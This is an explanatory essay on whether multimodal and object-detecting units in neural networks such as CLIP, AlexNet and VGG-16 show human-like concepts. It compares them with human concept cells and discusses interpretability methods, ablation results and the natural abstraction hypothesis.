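# Multimodal and visual neurons as evidence that networks form human-like concepts

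## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Multimodal neurons are parts of an artificial neural network that respond to one subject in several forms. The best known responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported finding it in CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match internet images with their captions.

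A unit that fires for Spider-Man however he appears seems to support both the claim that the network has learned the concept of Spider-Man and the claim that a single unit holds it. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben has traced a general version of this reasoning through the machine-learning literature. The argument is that networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people rely on concepts to perform them, so networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere. In many versions, that place is a single unit for each concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds solid evidence that networks perform well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and weak evidence that single units hold those concepts. A unit could fire for Spider-Man even if the network had nothing much like our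 concept of him, and a network could also have a concept that no single unit holds.

### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small ones, called units or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, f is the function and a is the output, called the unit's activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the unit fires.

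The units in an image network are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the final layer gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of object that might be in the picture. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning each unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where the unit's preferred pattern occurs. For such networks, "unit" usually means a whole channel.

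The weights start out random. Training, by a method called gradient descent, repeatedly measures the network's error on an example and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. In an ordinary image classifier, programmers specify the final answers, but training determines what the units in between respond to, so people have to discover this afterwards.

### How researchers find out what a unit does

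The simplest method uses dataset examples. A researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network, records one unit's activation for each, and looks at the images with the highest activations. If the top hundred all show dogs' heads, the unit appears to detect dogs' heads. This conclusion depends on the collection, which may lack images that would reveal a different preference, and on the viewer's guess about what the top images have in common.

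Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a unit, rather than searching a collection for one. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture and keeps the network's weights fixed. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats. This method, called gradient ascent, replaces the picture x with x + η∇a(x) at each step, where ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel on the activation and η sets the size of the step. It can produce degenerate images that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints, known as regularisation, that make the picture look more natural. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that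 the picture then depends partly on these constraints, which can introduce artefacts of their own.

Both methods show what makes a unit fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the network. To find that out, researchers use ablation. They switch the unit off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, then rerun the same test and measure what the network can no longer do. Removing a detector of cats' heads might barely change a classifier's average score over a thousand categories but still ruin its performance on cats, so a small drop in the average is little evidence that the unit is unimportant unless researchers also check the relevant categories individually.

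### What having a concept involves

Philosophers have never agreed on what concepts are. Freiesleben avoids the dispute by describing two roles that concepts play. In their abstractional role, concepts sort things. Someone who has the concept *metro* can tell, fairly competently, that it applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to most other things. In their functional role, concepts enable tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve moderately hard sums that she has never seen. Having a concept comes in degrees, since she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This standard is generous, and it makes *smartphone* a human concept today, though it was not one a hundred years ago.

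From these roles he derives two conditions that a part of a model must meet to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a group of units would represent addition if it were active each time the network added, and if removing it left the network unable to do ordinary sums.

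The coactivation condition needs tightening, because a unit that fired for every image would satisfy it for every concept. In practice, researchers look for selectivity, a much higher activation for instances of the concept than for anything else, which requires testing the unit on a wide range of things that are *not* Spider-Man. Testing functional role by ablation also has limits. If several units in a network do the same job, removing one may change nothing because the others carry on. An ablation with no effect is therefore evidence against the concept residing in that unit, but it leaves open whether the network has the concept at all. An ablation that impairs recognition isn't sufficient evidence either, since switching off a unit that detects red would presumably hurt the recognition of fire engines without showing that the unit represents them.

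The photographs, drawings and written words that make a unit fire are evidence about coactivation only. Collecting more of them doesn't show what functional role the unit has. Freiesleben says he would accept the claim about single units if someone showed him a network that met both conditions.

### What "human-like" adds

A network might meet both conditions for a concept and still have a version of it unlike ours. Its version could resemble ours in at least four further ways, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

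The most obvious way to compare a network's concepts with human ones is by their boundaries. Two people who share a concept roughly agree on what it covers. The Spider-Man neuron fires for spiders as well as for Spider-Man, but people who have the concept of Spider-Man don't count a house spider as an instance of him. It is also not always clear which human boundary a network should match. Räz describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour names, in which speakers of different languages divide the same colour chips into different categories, some finer and some coarser.

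The CLIP result was striking because single units responded to the same subject in different formats. A photograph of a man in a red mask and the printed letters s-p-i-d-e-r have almost no visual structure in common, so a unit that responds to both cannot be detecting one shape or texture. People connect the two without effort. Neuroscientists had already recorded cells in human patients that respond to a particular person in photographs, drawings and writing, and Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP units to these cells.

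A network's errors are also evidence of which features it uses. If it told pandas from gibbons by the features that people use, it should make mistakes on the same pictures as people. But adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Freiesleben follows Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in taking them as a sign that networks learn some features that people use and others that people ignore but that reliably predict the right answer, such as a weave typical of sweaters. He adds that networks and people may weight even shared features differently, since a person would let a panda's outline overrule a gibbon-like texture.

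A concept's relations to other concepts are harder to test. Räz separates a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. A unit could fire for all cats and only cats even if the network had learned none of this. Räz believes that networks do learn some such relations, but he shows why the standard methods have trouble confirming it. They identify a concept by a set of example images, and any set of images fits more than one meaning. The philosopher Florian Boge thinks that networks develop something in between, which he calls "functional concept proxies". These function as a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its links to other concepts.

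Goh and colleagues noted that neuroscientists sometimes speak of "concept neurons", but they avoided the phrase for CLIP's neurons because it might lead people to read too much into them. They preferred to compare these neurons to topics, since each fires most strongly for one subject and more weakly for things associated with it.

### Why people care

The claim matters in practice because, if a network's units stood for human concepts, people could in principle read its reasoning off its activations. Some tools already give users explanations built on that assumption, and Freiesleben worries that faulty assumptions will yield faulty explanations. The claim also bears on an old philosophical question about whether people are born with a capacity to find the real divisions in nature, as W. V. Quine believed, or arrive at their concepts because those concepts are good for prediction. A machine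 that started from random weights and ended up with our categories would favour the second view.

The largest claims, though, come from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) introduced a project to test the hypothesis that many kinds of learning system, including people, converge on the same abstractions of the world. An abstraction here is a summary of a thing that discards most of its detail and keeps what helps to predict its effects elsewhere. One of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Nobody knows the balls' starting positions exactly, and chaos magnifies that small uncertainty until all information about each ball's position is lost. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful to an observer outside the box.

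Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use roughly the same summaries.

He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and hopes to prove theorems about convergence. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) gives an intuitive case for convergence. A mouse fleeing a cat gains a great deal from tracking the cat's position and direction but nothing from tracking each of its hairs, because the effects of their movements fade before reaching the mouse. Almost any other creature or machine with an interest in the cat would track the same two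 quantities, whatever its goals.

Convergence matters for alignment because of what people value. Wentworth argues that people care about trees, cars and other people, and have no preferences about the quantum states that make these up. To make a machine act on human values, engineers must therefore find which of its internal quantities correspond to those objects. If convergence holds, the machine will have formed much the same concepts unprompted, and engineers only have to locate them. Otherwise, the machine's nearest equivalent of "person" might match ours throughout training but differ later in a situation that training never covered.

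Shared concepts would not be enough on their own, because a system can understand what people value and be indifferent to it. In a comment on a later survey of the evidence, Wentworth put the probability at 85 per cent or more that the hypothesis holds and the things humans care about are natural abstractions. He said he was less certain whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction.

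Critics have mostly attacked convergence. Human cultures already differ in their concepts despite having nearly identical brains. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators and modern sailors have great difficulty following each other's way of finding a route. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a simpler case, in which two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, and only the first could form an abstraction for blue. Wentworth accepts that a mind needs the relevant experience, and says that islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will not have subtly different ones. John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's post, suggested separating a strong version, in which there is one natural set of abstractions for everybody,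 from a weaker one, in which there is a manageable number of useful sets and ours is among them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a less ambitious alternative, which compares learning systems to sharks and dolphins, whose similar shapes evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, learning systems do often agree, but a change of architecture or training can break the agreement.

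CLIP entered this debate in the survey on which Wentworth commented, McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). This post on the forum LessWrong reviewed the evidence for and against the hypothesis nine months after the discovery of CLIP's multimodal neurons. McDougall judged that the neurons support "at least a weak form" of the hypothesis, because the network's top layers group images by idea in a way that closely matches human abstractions. The description came from OpenAI, which built CLIP. Its *Multimodal neurons* (2021) had called those layers "a loose semantic collection of ideas" and suggested that abstraction might be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision.

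McDougall's conclusion is modest, but it still seems too generous to the hypothesis. He saw no serious objection in units that respond to several unrelated things, or in image classifiers' tendency to rely on texture where people rely on shape, because such networks may be in a "valley of confused abstractions", too limited or too narrowly trained to form the full concept. He may be right, but the argument needs an independent way to tell which networks are in the valley. Without one, no unit can count against the hypothesis, because any that fails to match a human concept can be dismissed as a sign of an immature network. CLIP's training also makes it weaker evidence for convergence. Maxwell had observed, in the same comment on Wentworth's post, that training a system to predict English captions for pictures strongly encourages it to learn the abstractions of English.

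### Five other readings

A unit may fire for instances of a human concept because the network has learned that concept. Five other explanations fit the same observation, and some would weaken the claim more than others.

1. The unit tracks something that merely accompanies the concept. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and he warns that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of test images, a supposed detector of basketballs may be a detector of orange. Räz makes the same point about aeroplanes: where people see a plane, the network may be picking up a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The remedy is to separate the two, with basketballs of another colour and orange things that are not basketballs.

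2. The appearance comes from the method. A feature visualisation changes with the starting image, the random seed and the exact quantity that the program maximises. Freiesleben shows three visualisations of one unit in which people may make out cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Such pictures are strange and ambiguous, and viewers who hope to find human concepts in them are likely to do so. Dataset examples have a related weakness, in that they show only the extreme top of a unit's range. A label that someone has attached to a unit earns trust when it predicts the unit's response to images that played no part in choosing it.

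3. The network does not use the unit. Its activation may rise and fall with the concept while the rest of the network gets its answer by another route. Freiesleben cites work by Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) as a case in which removing a seemingly meaningful unit had little or no effect on a model's performance. Only interventions such as ablation can settle this, and the many famous examples that rest on pictures alone are all exposed to it.

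4. People supplied the concept through labels or captions. A network that must sort photographs into categories drawn up by people, or match them with sentences written by people, may end up with human categories because its training rewarded it for reproducing them. The unit might then represent the concept perfectly well, by both of Freiesleben's conditions. What suffers is the case for convergence, since the agreement would come from the training data and would say little about what a system left to itself would find in the world. Networks trained without labels or text make a better test, although even their images are mostly ones that people chose to take.

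5. The concept is spread over many units, and the one that caught the researcher's eye is a fragment of it or a lucky exception. OpenAI found that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, yet a search for a San Francisco neuron turned up nothing. Goh and colleagues likewise report that the vast majority of people whom CLIP models recognise have no unit of their own and that combinations of units represent them. This reading is compatible with the network having thoroughly human concepts. It means that single units are the wrong place to look for them, and that the handful which do match a familiar name may be a poor sample of how the network represents everything else.

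## Neurons for people and places in the human brain

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's units to human neurons that neuroscientists call "concept cells". Each of these cells responds to a particular person, place or thing, and the most famous fired when a patient saw Jennifer Aniston. Concept cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in each side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala. People need this region to form lasting memories.

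### How the 2005 experiment worked

The recordings come from patients with severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If other tests fail to locate it, they implant electrodes at sites chosen on medical grounds alone, then wait, often for a week or more, until enough seizures have occurred. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how a bundle of hair-thin wires runs through each electrode and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip. The wires pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons produce. One wire usually picks up several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by shape.

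*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports on 21 sessions with eight such patients. In a screening session, the researchers showed the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. To keep the patient's attention, the researchers asked them to press a key to indicate whether the picture showed a human face. They then identified the pictures that had made a neuron fire and tried to show the patient three to eight different views of the person or thing in each soon afterwards.

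The sorting produced 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 from small groups whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. Only 132 signals, about 13 per cent, responded to at least one picture. A signal counted as responding to a picture only if its typical spike count between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the average count before pictures appeared by more than five standard deviations. On average, the responsive signals responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

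To test whether a signal responded invariantly to a subject such as Aniston, the team measured the chance that a random picture of her produced more spikes than a random picture of something else. This chance equals the area under a curve that plots the share of her pictures above each spike-count threshold against the share of all other pictures above it. When the pictures are ranked by spike count, the area is 1 if all of hers rank above the rest and about 0.5 if they are scattered through the ranking. The team repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures, and counted a response as invariant only if the real set gave a larger area than all 99. Fifty-one of the 132 signals met this criterion, with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

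### What the cells responded to

The Jennifer Aniston cell was in the left hippocampus of one patient, who saw 87 pictures. It fired for all seven photographs that showed her alone, with nearly five spikes on average between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared, and was almost silent otherwise. Its firing separated these photographs perfectly from the other pictures, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00.

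That score depends on what counts as a picture of Jennifer Aniston. The cell did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, but the analysis classed those as "other" pictures, so the lack of response counted as correct. Anyone who knows who Aniston is would say that she is in those photographs, so even the most famous concept cell does not fully match the human concept.

A cell in another patient's right hippocampus is stronger evidence of abstraction, because the things it responded to have no shape or colour in common. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters "Halle Berry" on the screen. It did not fire for other images of Catwoman.

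The most telling example may be a patient who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A group of neurons in this patient's hippocampus fired for pictures of both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera", but not for "Eiffel Tower". The response seems to have followed what the patient believed the picture showed. The evidence is limited because the patient presumably found the two buildings alike, and because the signal came from several neurons rather than one. But visual resemblance would not explain the response to the written words.

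Only eight of the 132 responsive signals, or 6 per cent, reacted to both an individual and the matching written name, and to no other name. A follow-up, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), added names spoken by a synthesised voice. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Another, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, did the same for Saddam Hussein. The paper also reports that such responses can develop within a day or two, so they need not depend on long familiarity.

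### Why the discoverers reject "grandmother cells"

Journalists soon linked these cells to the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that stands for only one concept. The term comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in the 1960s, in which a surgeon erased a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the neurons that held it, then moved on to the concept of "grandmother". Some people also take the term to mean that each concept has only one such neuron, though Lettvin's surgeon had to destroy several thousand.

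Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for denying that they had found grandmother cells, which would each respond to only one person or object. First, some of their cells responded to more than one. Second, half an hour of testing covers a tiny part of what a patient can recognise, so a cell that responded to one subject might also have responded to others that weren't shown. Third, they found matches too quickly, because if a cell responded to only one of all the things a patient knew, a set of about a hundred pictures would rarely include it.

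*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from 34 sessions, with an average of 42 signals and 88 pictures in each. It put the number of neurons in the region at about a billion and used an earlier estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. If each signal came from one neuron and each concept had exactly one neuron, researchers would find a neuron that matched one of their pictures about once in 270,000 sessions (42 × 88 ÷ 1,000,000,000).

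If each neuron still stood for one concept, but the concepts shared the billion neurons equally, each concept would have tens of thousands of neurons. Even so, a session would produce only 42 × 88 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.4, matches if there were 10,000 concepts, and about 0.1 if there were 30,000. An average session actually contained about eight responsive signals. So either the pictured concepts have far more neurons than their equal share, or each neuron responds to many concepts.

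Waydo and colleagues estimated the fraction of things to which a neuron responds, which they call its sparseness, a. If a neuron responds to s of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s,

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred, the curve peaks at 1 per cent, but a value ten times smaller is still about a quarter as likely. One cell therefore settles very little. A version of the method that pooled the cells in each session, averaged over all 34, gave a mean of 0.54 per cent. At that rate a typical picture activates about five million neurons, and each neuron responds to somewhere between 50 and 150 different things.

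If every concept needed five million neurons devoted to it alone, the region's billion neurons would run out after about 185 concepts, far too few for everything a person knows. Waydo and colleagues leave open a version of this idea in which the neurons signal how recent or familiar a thing is. The region might then keep track of only a few hundred things at a time, and a neuron might respond to just one or a few of them.

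Their estimate is probably too high. The researchers had chosen pictures that patients knew well, and most neurons near a wire stay silent throughout a session, so they go uncounted. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) also showed that a single value of a for all neurons fits later data very badly. Magyar and Collins got a good fit for the hippocampus by assuming that 7 per cent of cells respond to 2.6 per cent of pictures and the other 93 per cent respond to only about 0.1 per cent. The typical cell is much closer to the grandmother ideal than the average suggests, but it would still respond to 10 to 30 objects out of 10,000 to 30,000. Magyar and Collins doubt that anyone could test the ideal directly, because researchers would have to record from one cell while showing the patient a large fraction of everything the patient knows.

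### Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow

Many of the cells that respond to more than one thing respond to related things. In an experiment the next day, the Aniston cell also fired for a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of such experiments, notes that Aniston was not in the picture. The Oprah Winfrey neuron also fired, though less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

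One explanation is that a large group of neurons represents each person, and these groups overlap when the patient associates two people, so some cells fire for both. Activity in one group could then spread to the other, which would help explain why thinking of Aniston may bring Kudrow to mind. A defender of grandmother cells can reply that the cell did stand for one concept, perhaps the blonde women in *Friends*, and that the experimenters had named it too narrowly.

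The reply is weak because it is hard to refute. Any two people whom a patient knows have something in common, so a broad enough label can cover whatever a cell responds to. New associations offer a better test, because the patient had no wider concept that covered both things before the experiment. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues mention research by Ison and colleagues on how these neurons rapidly encode new associations. This rapid encoding favours association, at least for some cells. The same question arises for an artificial unit that fires for both Spider-Man and spiders.

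### Memory, and whether context matters

Concept cells probably have little to do with recognising a face. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally, but they struggle to form new memories. The cells' timing is further evidence, because they start to fire about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, by which time the patient has probably already recognised it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that the cells help to turn what a person sees into long-term memories. Goh and colleagues quoted Quian Quiroga in their article on CLIP but acknowledged that they had left out the part about memory.

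In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) followed the cells from learning through to the next morning. They recorded 1,415 signals in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture. They used the term "concept cell" only for the 86 of these that also responded to the written name of the picture's subject. Each patient learned and then retold a short illustrated story built from pictures that had made the cells fire. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells became more active in the seconds before the picture they responded to reappeared, when the patient had to rely on memory. During deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells whose pictures belonged to the same story tended to fire together more than comparable pairs of unresponsive neurons, but the order of their firing didn't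 match the order of the story.

*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons responding to a particular person or place rarely changed their response when the story about that subject changed. In rats and monkeys, by contrast, neurons in the hippocampus often change their response when the surroundings or the task change. One might also expect cells that serve memory to distinguish one meeting with a person from another. The study tested nine patients with two stories about each of two people (or, in some sessions, places), set in different circumstances, such as a Christmas encounter with Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls. Thirty-three signals responded to one of the two subjects, and only one of them responded differently to the two stories. During recall, none of the 22 available signals did. A program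 given the activity of all the recorded neurons identified which subject the patient was being told about 84 per cent of the time, but identified the story only 46 per cent of the time, where chance was 50.

Rey and colleagues propose that the human brain stores an episode by activating several groups of cells together, such as one for Jackie Chan and another for the waterfalls, and that each group responds the same way in any story. This would make concept cells more abstract than the neurons of other animals. The matter is not yet settled. Two earlier studies of human neurons reported cells that did respond to particular combinations, though Rey and colleagues question both. Their patients also saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, and already knew all the people and places shown. It is also unclear how the result fits with an Aniston cell that did not respond when Brad Pitt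 was in the picture.

### What an artificial unit would have to share

An artificial unit comparable to the Halle Berry cell would have to respond to varied pictures of one subject and to its written name, and stay near zero for a wide range of other things, including close associates of that subject. Researchers can test this more thoroughly in a network than neuroscientists can in a patient, because they can run millions of images through a network, while a patient would tire.

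The Sydney Opera House case suggests a more demanding test using pictures that the network misidentifies. If a unit reflects how the network identifies a picture, it should fire when the network misidentifies a stranger as Spider-Man. If it only detects red masks and web patterns, its activation should depend on whether the picture contains them, regardless of how the network identifies the picture.

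Testing a unit with pictures cannot show whether it plays a role in memory like a concept cell's. Concept cells fire when a patient remembers someone who is not in view, can acquire a new preference within days, and become active again during sleep. CLIP computes its response to each image afresh, and its weights stay fixed after training, so it does not recall past encounters with Spider-Man. Even if a unit responded to every picture as the Halle Berry cell does, the similarity could be limited to the second or so after a picture appears.

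Picture tests cannot establish a neuron's functional role either, in humans or in networks. These experiments showed that concept cells are active when a concept is presented, but none of them switched the cells off to see what the patient could no longer do. Researchers have to infer the cells' role from brain damage, which destroys far more than one kind of cell. In a network, they can test a neuron's role directly by ablating it.

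## Object detectors in image classifiers

Six years after the Jennifer Aniston recordings appeared, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) at Google and Stanford tested whether a comparable unit, a "grandmother neuron", could arise in an artificial network without labelled examples. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network to reconstruct each frame from the network's activations, with a penalty that favoured keeping few units active. No labels identified which frames showed a face or a cat. If such a neuron could arise this way, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together simply by seeing a lot of them.

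After training, the team showed the network 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them faces, and found for each unit the activation threshold that best separated faces from everything else. The best unit sorted 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple templates cut from the training frames scored 74 per cent. When the team removed the frames in which a standard program detected a face and trained the network again, its best unit scored only 72.5 per cent, so the original unit's accuracy depended partly on the faces in the videos. The cat unit, which became the famous one after the team presented the work in 2012, was less accurate, at about 75 per cent. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, so the unit eliminated less than a third of the errors made that way.

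The face and cat units can't have come from labels, though people had still chosen what to film. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found many more such units in a network trained with labels for scenes but not for the objects in them. They trained it on 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, isolated the regions responsible, and paid online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark any that did not fit. They accepted a worker's label if more than 75 per cent of the images fitted it.

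In the last convolutional layer, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. The rest did, but an object rarely had only one unit. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful it was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also removed pieces from photographs, starting with the least important, for as long as the network still recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedroom photographs. So the network seems to have learned *bed* because beds help identify bedrooms. The same architecture trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with many animal categories, had 15 units for dogs. These are human concepts, but the task that people set influenced which ones appeared.

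### How Network Dissection works

The workers' labels depended on 60 images per unit and on the workers' judgement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced both with a calculation:

1. Collect images whose regions already have names. Their collection covers nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can have several labels, such as *cat*, *leg* and *black*.
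2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection.
4. Enlarge the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the labelled one, and divide by the number that lie in either, with both counts summed over the relevant images. This score is the intersection over union, or IoU.
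6. Give the unit the label with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the region a unit marks and the region labelled *lamp* each contain 1,000 pixels and share 77. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, and 77 ÷ 1,923 = 0.04. A unit can therefore count as a lamp detector even if about 92 per cent of the region it marks lies outside the lamp.

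The 0.04 threshold is stricter than it sounds. A unit that marked 0.5 per cent of all pixels at random would score no more than about 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is at least eight times the score expected by chance. The highest possible score is also low. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marks only 0.5 per cent can score no more than about 0.1, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept.

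The labels are less reliable than the scores. The team tested them on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that much of this research uses. For units in its last convolutional layer that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. The program labelled one unit in an earlier layer *crosswalk* where a person had written "horizontal lines". Räz explains that such errors are hard to avoid because the program can only choose labels from its list. If a unit tracks something that isn't on the list, even the best available label will be wrong.

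A list of 1,200 concepts and a low threshold might produce matches for almost anything. Bau and colleagues checked for this with a rotation test. At each position in the image, the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer give 256 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes turns each coordinate into a weighted mixture of all the units. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. If f(x) is the layer's output, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so the network gives the same answers as before.

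The rotated axes, which are random mixtures of units, matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original units, and smaller rotations produced smaller losses. This means that people can't read concepts equally well into any mixture of units. The units and mixtures were tested against the same list of concepts with the same threshold, so lenient scoring can't explain the difference. But the test compared units only with random mixtures, and a carefully chosen mixture might still match a concept better than any unit does. The rotated network is also exactly as accurate as the original, so good performance doesn't require concepts to line up with units.

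Bau and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained without labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These had many texture detectors but fewer object detectors than versions trained with labels. A version that had learned to colour in grey pictures, and so never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. These results are some evidence against the idea that any learner will form detectors for the objects humans recognise, although AlexNet was a small network and these were early training methods.

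### What happens when researchers remove the units

Freiesleben finds the detailed results of Network Dissection less impressive than its overall story. Even the best units shown overlap with their concepts by only 30 per cent. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 threshold for any concept, while 37 units match *airplane*. He looks to ablation for evidence that units play a functional role, finds an average loss of about 8 per cent for a category, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

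A unit can trace an object's outline badly and still detect the object, which weakens his point about overlap. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a larger network that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer had an overlap of only 0.09 with aeroplanes. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose pictures and categories they had not used in training. A simple threshold on the unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent (the average of the share of aeroplanes it accepts and the share of other objects it rejects).

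Morcos and colleagues (2018) began the argument over ablation when they found that removing units highly selective for one category hurt a network's overall accuracy no more than removing other units. They warned that studying such units might be misleading. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding but objected to the use of overall accuracy, because an average over 365 categories can hide a large drop in accuracy on one of them.

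In their own ablations, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each category separately. Switching off a unit in AlexNet that fired for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that fired for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points, and the network also did worse on fountains and hot springs. For more than half the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Some large losses would appear by chance among 365 categories, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of units for comparison. This lowered accuracy on individual categories less than removing single units did.

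The losses also add up. Removing the five units that mattered most to a category cost it 28 points on average, and removing ten cost it more than 40, while removing units at random cost almost nothing. In VGG-16, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues report what happened to the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

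| Units kept, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing those 20 units lowered the network's accuracy over all scenes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The results for other categories were similar to those for ski resorts. On average, removing a category's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on different ones, so the result isn't an artifact of how the units were selected.

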